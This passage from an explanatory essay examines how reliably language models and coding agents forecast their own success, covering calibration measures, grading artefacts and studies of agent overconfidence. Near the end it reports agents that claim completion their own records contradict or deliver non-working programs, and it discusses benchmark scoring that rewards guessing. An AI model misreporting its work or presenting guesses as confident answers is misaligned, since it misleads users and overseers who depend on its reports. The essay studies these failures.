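| B | 50% | 0.09 | 36% | 0.80 | 28% |
| Lower forecast on 10 tasks, with 5 of 5 failures | 95% | 0.0225 | 47% | 0.97 | 65% |
| Lower forecast on 23 tasks, with 4 of 5 failures | 95% | 0.005 | 10% | 0.80 | 20% |

Resolution divided by the uncertainty term is the better figure for comparing models. It runs from 0 to 1 whatever the success rate, and it equals the skill score the forecasts would have after perfect recalibration. Noise is also easier to judge on this scale, because uninformative forecasts in 10 bins of 10 tasks each average about 0.09 at any success rate.

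This share also depends on how often a model fails, not just on how well it tells success from failure. B and the model in the last row have the same AUROC, because each gives its higher forecast to 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures. Their shares differ because the model in the last row rarely fails. Of the 23 tasks to which it gives its lower forecast, 19 are fine, so most checks would be wasted. Of the 50 tasks to which B gives its lower forecast, only 10 are fine. AUROC compares one success with one failure at a time, so it doesn't reflect how common failures are, and a comparison across success rates needs both AUROC and this share. The comparison also needs enough failures. At a 95% success rate, 100 tasks contain about five, and moving one of them from one forecast group to the other can change the result a great deal.

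### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks in an easy set and 10% of those in a hard set of the same size, and forecasts 90% on every easy task and 10% on every hard one. Across both sets, resolution is 0.16 and AUROC is 0.9. Within either set, all the forecasts are the same, so resolution is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent example with two questions and ten answers to each. All of model B's resolution could likewise come from distinguishing small fixes from redesigns.

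Meteorologists encountered this problem earlier. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so forecasts of whether the temperature will be above zero are based on random draws from each island's usual temperatures. As they moved the islands' average temperatures apart, the pooled Brier and AUROC-based skill scores both rose, even though the forecasts contained no information about the day's weather. The effect was also large in real data. A score for yes-or-no forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day in the United States was about 0.415 with all locations pooled, but about 0.28 when they scored places with similar rainfall frequency separately and averaged the results.

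Resolution of this kind helps only a user who can't already tell the easy tasks from the hard ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC to show how much of each kind of information it can contain:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. In an evaluation with one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is 0. Even a very high AUROC then can't show that the forecasts contain anything beyond difficulty. On 192,000 outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut got an AUROC of 0.873 from a measure of problem difficulty alone.

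A pooled figure can also hide poor results on some types of question. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions, one model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than guessing, on natural science. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), agreement among a Gemini model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on visual questions and 0.45 on audio questions, where more agreement went with slightly more errors.

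Reporting results separately for each task set avoids both problems, but combining them into one number requires choosing weights. Suppose resolution is 36% of the uncertainty term on a set where the model succeeds half the time, and 0% on an equally large set where it succeeds 95% of the time. The plain average is 18%. Dividing total resolution by the total of the uncertainty terms gives 30%, because the set with less predictable outcomes counts for more. Hamill and Juras suggest weighting each group's skill by its number of samples. They also recommend running the whole calculation on forecasts that only repeat each group's base rate, to check that the measured skill is zero.

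### What other measures miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between forecast and success rate across bins. It is 0 for model A, 0.325 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.6 for D. Like the reliability term, ECE doesn't measure resolution, so A scores perfectly, and B scores only a little better than C even though C's forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all of D's forecasts go into one bin, the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.5, so D's ECE drops from 0.6 to 0.

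Small samples inflate ECE just as they inflate the reliability term. In the ten-bin example, almost perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.12. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so it is worst for the best-calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the bias may differ between models, so comparing them may not cancel it out. The paper proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by measuring how much a learned recalibration improves predictions on held-out data. A poor recalibration can only make this estimate too low.

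AUROC doesn't require bins, but it depends only on the order of the forecasts. B's AUROC would still be 0.8 if its forecasts were 20% and 10%, so AUROC alone can't show whether a model is overconfident.

Psychologists also object that AUROC tends to be higher when the task is easier for whoever is doing it. Their alternative starts from tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. They measure performance by $d'$, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from the two kinds of sentence. A larger $d'$ also leaves more evidence for judging whether an answer was right. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio, meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, is 1 if the ratings use all the available evidence.

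Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratio and AUROC for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination of model and task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC followed $d'$ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, AUROC and M-ratio gave opposite rankings. DeepSeek's confidence when judging whether sentences were positive had a higher AUROC than Mistral's when telling speech from writing, but a lower M-ratio.

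Meta-$d'$ is of limited use for delegated work, because fixing a bug or answering an open question isn't a choice between two alternatives. Researchers can still apply the method by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives. But Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the M-ratio (meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$) stays near 1 whatever the model does. Even where the M-ratio works, it measures how efficiently a model uses its evidence, while a user deciding which patches to check cares how well the forecasts separate correct patches from incorrect ones. A strong model with a mediocre M-ratio may well do that better than a weaker model with a higher one.

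Cacioli instead uses normalised mutual information (the last column of the table above). This is the information that confidence provides about correctness (the log score's resolution) divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. It therefore misses the same problems as resolution and has the same value for B and the sign-reversed D. It also has the same upward bias in small samples, about 0.07 bits in the ten-bin example. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the information found by chance.

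### A result that came from the grader

Cacioli applied the measure to four small open-weight models: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words), for 224,000 trials in all. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On the trivia questions at the standard temperature, the share of information ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the base Llama.

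The headline finding in an earlier version of the paper was more striking: ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Mistral had the lowest accuracy (42.7%) and the most informative confidence (33%).

The program that graded the answers caused much of this pattern. It accepted exact matches and near-identical strings but rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and Mistral wrote long answers. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that accepts any answer containing the correct name and recalculated everything. Mistral's accuracy rose to 56.0%, and its share of information fell to 21%, which moved it from first place to third. On a second set of questions, its share fell from 24% to 9%. The rank correlation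 between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on trivia and to 0.00 on the second set, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier paper covering three of the same models, reported a human check in which the grader missed 30.1% of correct answers. The paper argued that this would lower the results uniformly and leave the order of conditions unchanged, because a model's answers are equally long-winded at every temperature. That argument might hold for one model at different temperatures, but it fails for comparisons between models that differ in how much they write.

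The corrected grader also makes mistakes. In a further check on seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and the rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli calls the new values better than the old ones but not final, so the twofold range is provisional too. The main comparison that survived is that models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy when only the more confident half of their answers counted. With four models, even a perfect rank correlation is modest evidence. Mutual information, the more elaborate measure, ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so it did not change any conclusion about which model was best.

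Grading errors distort the reliability term and resolution, even when they are random. Suppose a grader rejects 30% of model B's successes, regardless of the forecast. The measured success rates for the two groups fall from 80% and 20% to 56% and 14%. The reliability term rises from 0.136 to 0.233, so B looks more overconfident than it is. Resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.044, and AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

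Grading errors that depend on the forecast can make uninformative forecasts appear to have resolution. Suppose two equal-sized groups of answers both succeed half the time, but the grader rejects 40% of the successes in the lower-forecast group because those answers are longer. The apparent success rates are then 50% and 30%, and resolution is 0.01 instead of 0. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for AUROC, showing that errors correlated with confidence favour some methods over others, while unrelated errors add noise. Its human review of 450 answers traced part of the bias to answer length, which affected some confidence measures and some graders. Language models used as graders agreed best with people. Evaluators using any automatic grader should have people check a sample of its verdicts, separately for each model and for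 high and low forecasts.

### A minimum report

A useful report on self-forecasts starts with the success rate and the mean forecast, because the difference between them shows overall overconfidence. Model B's success rate is 50% and its mean forecast is 82.5%. The success rate also gives the uncertainty term, so readers can calculate the maximum resolution and compare B with other models.

The reliability term and resolution come next, with a note of the bins and any bias correction. Both need confidence intervals. If B's 100 tasks are a random sample with 50 at each forecast value, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.08 to 0.19 for the reliability term and 0.05 to 0.14 for resolution, so even when the result is clear, the size of resolution is uncertain by a factor of almost three. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found that intervals for AUROC were about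 eight times as wide on a set of 164 answers as on one of 10,541, and concluded that the smaller set could not be used to rank the methods being compared.

Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the tasks. If the model attempted each task several times, the resampling should keep those attempts together. But a bootstrap interval for uncorrected resolution cannot extend below 0, so it is a poor test of whether the forecasts carry any information. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, as Cacioli did with confidence, shows how much resolution chance alone would produce.

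AUROC belongs in the report because resolution would be the same if the order of the forecasts were reversed, so that higher forecasts went with lower success rates. The last item is a reliability diagram, which plots each group's success rate against its forecast, with the number of tasks beside each point. Forecasts are calibrated where the points fall on the diagonal, and the vertical distance of all the points from a horizontal line at the overall success rate shows resolution. B's diagram has two points, at forecasts of 95% and 70%, both below the diagonal. The first is 30 percentage points above the overall success rate of 50%, and the second is 30 points below it and much further from the diagonal.

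## Why forecasts fail to separate success from failure

Low resolution has several causes. Asking the model a different question can help when it has relevant information that its forecast leaves out, but not when it lacks that information. Most of the evidence comes from short questions with known answers, which are easier to study than long tasks.

### Replies that cluster on a few numbers

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they tend to use only a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

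A model that uses only a few different numbers in its forecasts can still keep most of the possible resolution. Suppose its true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it sorts its tasks into low, middle and high groups of equal size. The groups' success rates are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so resolution is 0.074. If the model gave every task its exact chance, resolution would be 0.083, so using three numbers keeps 89% of it. The loss is much larger when one number covers most of the tasks, because tasks with very different chances then get the same forecast.

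Dai and Wang tested how much the choice of confidence scale matters. They measured sensitivity with meta-$d'$, calculated here from how often right and wrong answers receive confidence above a high cut-off. All six models, and a seventh added for this test, scored higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale, but only by 0.03 to 0.12. If confidence follows the bell curves that the measure assumes, the largest gain would raise AUROC from about 0.81 to 0.83. Every model scored lower on a scale from 0 to 5 than on the usual one.

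Less familiar scales also made the models' confidence less informative. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models kept replying near the top instead of using the whole range, and GPT-5.2's meta-$d'$ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of the replies. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text.

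The evidence for the 0–20 scale has two weaknesses. With a cut-off 95% of the way up the scale, replies of 96 to 100 count as high on the usual scale, but only a reply of 20 does on the shorter one, so part of the gain may come from where the cut-off falls. Some of the published figures also conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all questions, so the questions it rated 100 were barely easier for it than the rest. This means its AUROC can't be much above 0.6, even if its other replies separated right from wrong perfectly, but the paper reports 0.79. A shorter scale is easy to try, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to turn an uninformative forecast into a good one.

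### Confidence that follows the decision to answer

Stated confidence can vary widely between tasks and still have low resolution if it tracks something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tests one possibility, the model's commitment to its answer. In the first stage, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. In the second, which the first prompt doesn't mention, the model is given its answer again and either shows it to a user or replies "I don't know". Kumaran then uses the same ratings to calculate two AUROCs, one for predicting whether the answer is right and one for predicting whether the model shows it.

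In four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. The ratings were better at predicting the decision to show the answer than at predicting correctness, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16 across these four models and four reasoning models, over several question sets and prompts. By contrast, the token probability of the chosen option predicted both about equally well in the models without reasoning, with AUROCs for correctness between 0.62 and 0.80.

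A gap between the AUROC for showing an answer and the AUROC for correctness doesn't by itself show that confidence measures the wrong thing. The gap may arise only because the model uses its confidence to decide which answers to show. Suppose model B shows the answers it rates 0.95 and withholds those it rates 0.7. Its forecasts then have an AUROC of 1 for the decision, while their AUROC for correctness is still 0.8.

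Kumaran removed from the models' confidence ratings whatever the token probability could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. With ratings on a ten-level verbal scale, the remainder still predicted the decision for all eight combinations of model and question set (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the token probability, the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69.

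The models' internal activations fit this account. Just after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before it saw the second prompt, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would show the answer. A probe for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. Kumaran also altered the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the model withheld its answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations at the same point explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.

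The argument relies on token probability being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. In reasoning models it often isn't, probably because the reasoning has settled the answer before the model writes the final token. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons with such models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that which measure does better also depends on the text before the answer. In five small open models, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the researchers placed the answer after the bare question, and 0.76 when they placed it after the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence had an average of 0.70. Kumaran reads the probability when the model picks an option, which is closer to placing the answer after its original prompt.

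A user can therefore avoid part of the problem by using token probabilities instead of stated confidence, if the probabilities are visible and the model answers directly. The possible gain is limited. The probe scored 0.66, about the same as stated confidence and token probability combined, so there was little more information about correctness to recover in that test, at least in a form a simple probe can read.

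### Difficulty for any model

Forecasts may reflect little more than how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues' two models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), a larger study, finds almost no such advantage across 20 models and six sets of questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. Before attempting each question, a model said yes or no to whether it could answer it, in some cases without a supporting text.

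Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, then on questions where one model forecasts success and the other forecasts failure, the first should do better. Comparing two models on the same question removes the effect of its general difficulty, which applies to both. They measured the relationship with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, between the difference in the two models' confidence and the difference in their results.

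If two models each predict their own successes as well as model B does, and their successes are unrelated, $\tau$ is about 0.56. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers the value they could reach, but the observed averages were only 0.037 on factual questions from the SQuAD test set, 0.025 on competition mathematics and 0.072 on MathBench, an easier mathematics set.

Even these small values need not reflect detailed self-knowledge. Suppose a strong and a weak model both predict success on easy questions and failure on very hard ones. On questions of medium difficulty, the strong model predicts success and succeeds, while the weak one predicts failure and fails. Each model could make these predictions from a rough estimate of its overall ability. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar success rates, the correlation disappeared on every set except MathBench.

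On MathBench, the correlation came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median was 0.129. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while working out whether they could, as Barkan and colleagues also observed. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. A user who only wants a good forecast may not care about the distinction, but such a forecast takes about as much work as solving the problem.

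In another test, Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used each model's share of yes replies as its forecast. They compared this with the average of one reply from every model. The group average predicted the selected model's results better in six of seven cases, and the two were almost equal in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the group average had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.62 for the model's own replies.

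These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A single yes or no can't distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance, and random variation in both the replies and the answers pushes $\tau$ towards zero, so the study could miss a modest amount of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues used a more sensitive test, with trained forecasts and repeated answers to each question. Both findings could be right if models have some information about their own abilities that they don't report when someone simply asks.

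Some evidence suggests that the models' replies leave information out. Before answering yes or no, the models wrote a short justification. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the justification, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe" or "stuck". On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC for Gemini Flash was 0.79, while the model's own replies scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The question's features alone gave 0.66, so the justification added a good deal. The classifier had the advantage of learning from graded answers to the same kind of question, but the result shows that a user with such graded answers could get more information from the text than from the yes or no.

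Better elicitation can recover some information about whether a model will succeed, though there is little evidence that this information would be specific to that model. Forecasts of general difficulty can still help a user choose which tasks to check, but they are of little use for deciding which of two equally strong models should get a task.

### Difficulty that appears only during the attempt

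Sometimes nobody could make an informative forecast before the work begins. Suppose a bug report could describe either of two equally common faults, and an agent repairs one kind 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time. However the agent is prompted, its best forecast from the report alone is 55% every time. That forecast is calibrated but has no resolution. Once a test reveals which fault it is, the agent can forecast 90% or 20%, and resolution rises to 0.12.

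Kumaran's probes separated correct from incorrect answers to factual questions better after Gemma 4 had answered than before. The AUROC rose from 0.53 at the end of the question to 0.66 just after the answer. Questions alone can still contain useful information, as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) forecasts show, and a probe at one position can miss information that the model has in another form.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied forecasts for whole tasks. They gave four language models tables of data from surveys, finance, medicine and other fields, and had them predict one column from the others without any training examples. They also described the dataset and the target column to each model and asked how well it would do. These self-ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to success. The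 pattern of the model's predictions on new rows was more informative, even though the researchers measured it without the correct answers.

A dataset's subject was a poor guide to how well a model performed. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. A model could predict one column of a table very well and another no better than chance. Some columns are harder to predict for any method. When Ren and colleagues measured performance relative to a conventional model trained on labelled data, the share of variation between datasets rose to 53%. A description names the target column but may not show how closely that column is related to the others.

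Missing information of this kind may help explain why coding agents' forecasts sometimes separate successes from failures hardly better than chance. A user can't get that information by rewording the request, but can get it by having part of the work done first, such as a trial on a few examples or a first run of the tests, and then asking for the forecast.

### What ratings of effort and ability add

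If a confidence rating leaves out information that the model has, other questions might bring it out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with the ratings described earlier, which the models gave after answering. Effort ratings had the best resolution on average, but resolution varied greatly between models. The table shows resolution for six of the twelve models on the harder tasks, as a percentage of the uncertainty term, calculated from the study's figures.

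| Model | Success rate | Confidence | Effort | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 39% | 18% | 30% | 16% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 27% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 19% | 25% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52% | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 28% | 11% | 24% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 6% | 26% | 7% |

Effort had higher resolution than confidence for all twelve models on the harder tasks and ten on the standard tasks. For Gemini and Llama, confidence provided very little information, while effort provided about as much as it did for the other models. Ability also had higher resolution than confidence for eleven models on the harder tasks, though often by a tiny margin.

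The best rating depended on the kind of task. On tasks that call for a procedure, such as writing code, the average AUROC was 0.77 for effort and 0.68 for confidence. On factual recall, ability did best at 0.86, followed by confidence at 0.83 and effort at 0.68. This makes sense if effort ratings reflect how much work a problem seems to need, since a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one.

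Part of effort's advantage may come from how the models use the scale. Their effort ratings covered the whole range from 1 to 10, while their confidence ratings stayed mostly near the top, so effort ratings could differ between tasks that received similar confidence ratings. More elaborate questions about confidence sometimes closed the gap. On a smaller selection of tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.89 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a confidence for each, matching its ability rating from the simple prompt. For Qwen and Llama, effort ratings still separated successes from failures much better than confidence ratings from the two prompts that asked for step-by-step work.

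However, much of the information in effort seems to be about general difficulty. The twelve models ranked the tasks by effort in similar orders, with an agreement score above 0.8 (1 means identical rankings), compared with below 0.6 for confidence. The study's statistical controls also support this. On the harder tasks, adding effort to a prediction based on prompt length improved a measure of fit by 0.095, while adding confidence improved it by 0.072. When the prediction already used a language model's ratings of task difficulty, effort added only 0.009 and confidence 0.011.

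Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value after these controls. Most of the effects remained statistically significant, but they became much smaller, and effort was no longer the strongest predictor. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the rating depends on the model as well as the task. But a model's lower average effort rating doesn't help identify which of its tasks will fail. For a user who already knows which kinds of task are hard, effort may add little more than confidence does.

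A classifier trained on past results to combine all seven ratings had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.17 higher than confidence alone, averaged over groups of models. A plain average of the ratings did worse than confidence. The other ratings therefore contain information that the confidence rating leaves out, but a user needs a record of graded tasks to make full use of it. Some of the gain may again come from the classifier distinguishing between the 38 kinds of task.

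The models gave all of those ratings after answering. In a separate experiment on the harder tasks, they gave ratings first and could then decline to answer. When Claude could decline but was not asked to rate anything, it was right on 32% of the questions it answered. This rose to 35% when it first rated its confidence, 39% when it rated the effort it expected to need, and 42% when it rated confidence, effort and ability. For Gemini, rating all three raised the figure only from 52.5% to 53.2%. Its ratings became more informative when it considered effort and ability, but it rarely declined the questions it was going to get wrong. A user could still benefit from such ratings by setting the threshold for declining instead of leaving that decision to the model.

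## Why models are confident about work that fails

Model B forecast at least a 70% chance of success on all 50 tasks it failed, but recalibration corrects only 40 of these confident errors. Those 40 had forecasts of 70%, which recalibration lowers to 20%. The other ten had forecasts of 95%, as did 40 tasks the model completed. Recalibration lowers all 50 of those forecasts to 80%, so the ten failures still have the same high forecast as the successes and need a different remedy.

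B's confidence in the 40 failures at 0.7 comes from a shifted scale, meaning that its forecasts are too high but their order is informative. The 10 at 0.95 are unrecognised failures, which are failures that get the same forecast as tasks that mostly succeed. These confident errors also lower B's resolution, which would rise from 0.09 to 0.17 if B gave the 10 tasks a separate forecast, even 0.9. All 50 of model C's failures are unrecognised, because C gives every task 0.9.

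### Forecasts before short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench test set. One prompt asked for the chance of solving the task in a single attempt and warned that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences, and a separate prompt asked for the code. All the models were overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they tended to give higher chances to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. Knowing how hard each task was for models in general would have helped with these predictions, since all the models in the original comparison solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193.

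GPT-4.1's confidence ratings were shifted upwards, and it did not recognise many of its failures. In a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a rule that accepted any task GPT-4.1 rated above 50% accepted every task. The best cut-off for separating its successes from its failures was 97%. The post's figures imply that the share of successes rated above 97% was only about 20 percentage points higher than the share of failures rated above it.

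That is little information. If GPT-4.1 succeeds on half its tasks and half the tasks fall on each side of the cut-off, its success rate is 60% above the cut-off and 40% below it. Its resolution is then 0.01, compared with 0.09 for model B. Recalibration would remove most of the overconfidence, but a user would still have little idea which tasks to check.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues expected models to forecast their own success more accurately once they had started work. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which involves fixing a reported problem in an existing code repository. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and updated their forecasts after every call and after submitting the fix. The researchers told the models that they would be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, not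 on whether they succeeded.

All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, so AUROC improved at first. Their forecasts then rose on tasks they would fail too, though more slowly, and AUROC fell below its starting value. This could happen if completing a step looks like progress whether or not the fix is right, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Several Sonnet models separated successes from failures much better when asked to reflect on the finished fix, so their late forecasts had left out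 some information they could still use.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the benchmark is dated too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the top entries on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail the same 51. Newer studies of other tasks also find overconfidence, but the models' forecasts of success don't always rise during the work.

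The table shows the mean forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment on 100 harder repository tasks, with AUROC in brackets.

| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
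| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After reading the finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

Here the forecasts fell during the work, then jumped when an agent saw the finished patch. They may differ from the Sonnet results because they came from separate agents reading the record of the work, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing it. The forecasts mostly fell for successes and failures alike, and the two averages stayed within about five percentage points of each other, so the drop did little to show which attempts were going wrong. But with 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction.

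*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. At the start, the models forecast that they would complete nearly everything, and they lowered their forecasts towards the true result as they worked. Even at the end, most forecasts were too high, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 9% to 35%. Meanwhile, the agents' estimates of how much they had already done became more biased. *EmbodiedMonitor* suggests that progress is easy to judge at the start, when almost nothing is done, but harder later, when an agent has to check whether each new action worked and whether earlier results still hold.

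The same difficulty could affect coding agents, but it doesn't explain all of their false reports. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and tested the results on cases the builders hadn't seen. The builders often delivered programs that read as complete but didn't work, and made claims of completion that their own records contradicted. A failure that shows up only on unseen cases may be impossible to recognise beforehand, but when an agent's own record contradicts its claim, a reviewer could find the error by reading the record.

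### Telling a shifted scale from unrecognised failures

Kaddour and colleagues compared two ways of reviewing a finished patch. An ordinary reviewer judged whether the patch was correct, and another was told to look for bugs before giving a forecast. Looking for bugs helps the reviewer tell failing patches from working ones only if it lowers forecasts more for the failing patches, rather than lowering all forecasts equally.

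Bug-hunting lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 12 percentage points on failing patches and 11 on working ones, and didn't improve AUROC. Recalibrating the ordinary reviewer's forecasts corrected their scale far better, reducing ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated forecasts must have been nearly the same for every patch. If the original forecasts for working and failing patches followed bell curves of equal width, their resolution was about 0.004, or 2% of the uncertainty term. The very low ECE also suggests that the recalibrated forecasts varied little, because calibrated forecasts spread over several bins would usually have an ECE above 0.01 on 100 tasks by chance alone.

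When the reviewer hunted for bugs instead of doing an ordinary review, Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that bug-hunting caught some failures that ordinary review had missed, though neither difference was statistically significant. One of the failing patches was a one-line change that added an identifier to the fields that a library catalogue's search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response.

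An agent that sees a plausible patch can also overlook a risk that was clear earlier. For a task involving a browser's dark mode, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't check. An agent reviewing the finished patch found the logic sound and forecast 82%, but the patch failed.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

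Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. The initial training on text produces errors wherever nothing in the text separates true statements from false ones. They prove this by using the model as a classifier. Let $V$ be a set of valid statements and $E$ a set of plausible errors. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model's probability of generating it is above $1/|E|$. Its test set is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half random errors. Then

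$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration that initial training tends to make small. The factor of two arises because each error has a probability of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test set, but the model generates any error that it misclassifies with a probability above $1/|E|$.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the classifier can't tell the true date from the 364 wrong ones. Its misclassification rate is close to a half, so almost every date the model gives will be wrong. A calibrated model would make these errors with low confidence, because it would spread its probability over the whole year. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, so a user who repeated the question would see that the model was guessing.

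The second part of the argument is that models guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a broken patch scores the same as no patch. Developers who select and train models to score well on such benchmarks will get models that guess.

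This is a good explanation for why an agent submits a doubtful patch, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent gives that patch a high chance of success. A model would get the same benchmark score whether it gave its guess a 20% or a 95% chance of being right. Training a model to present guesses as answers could also raise the probabilities it states, but the proof doesn't show this.

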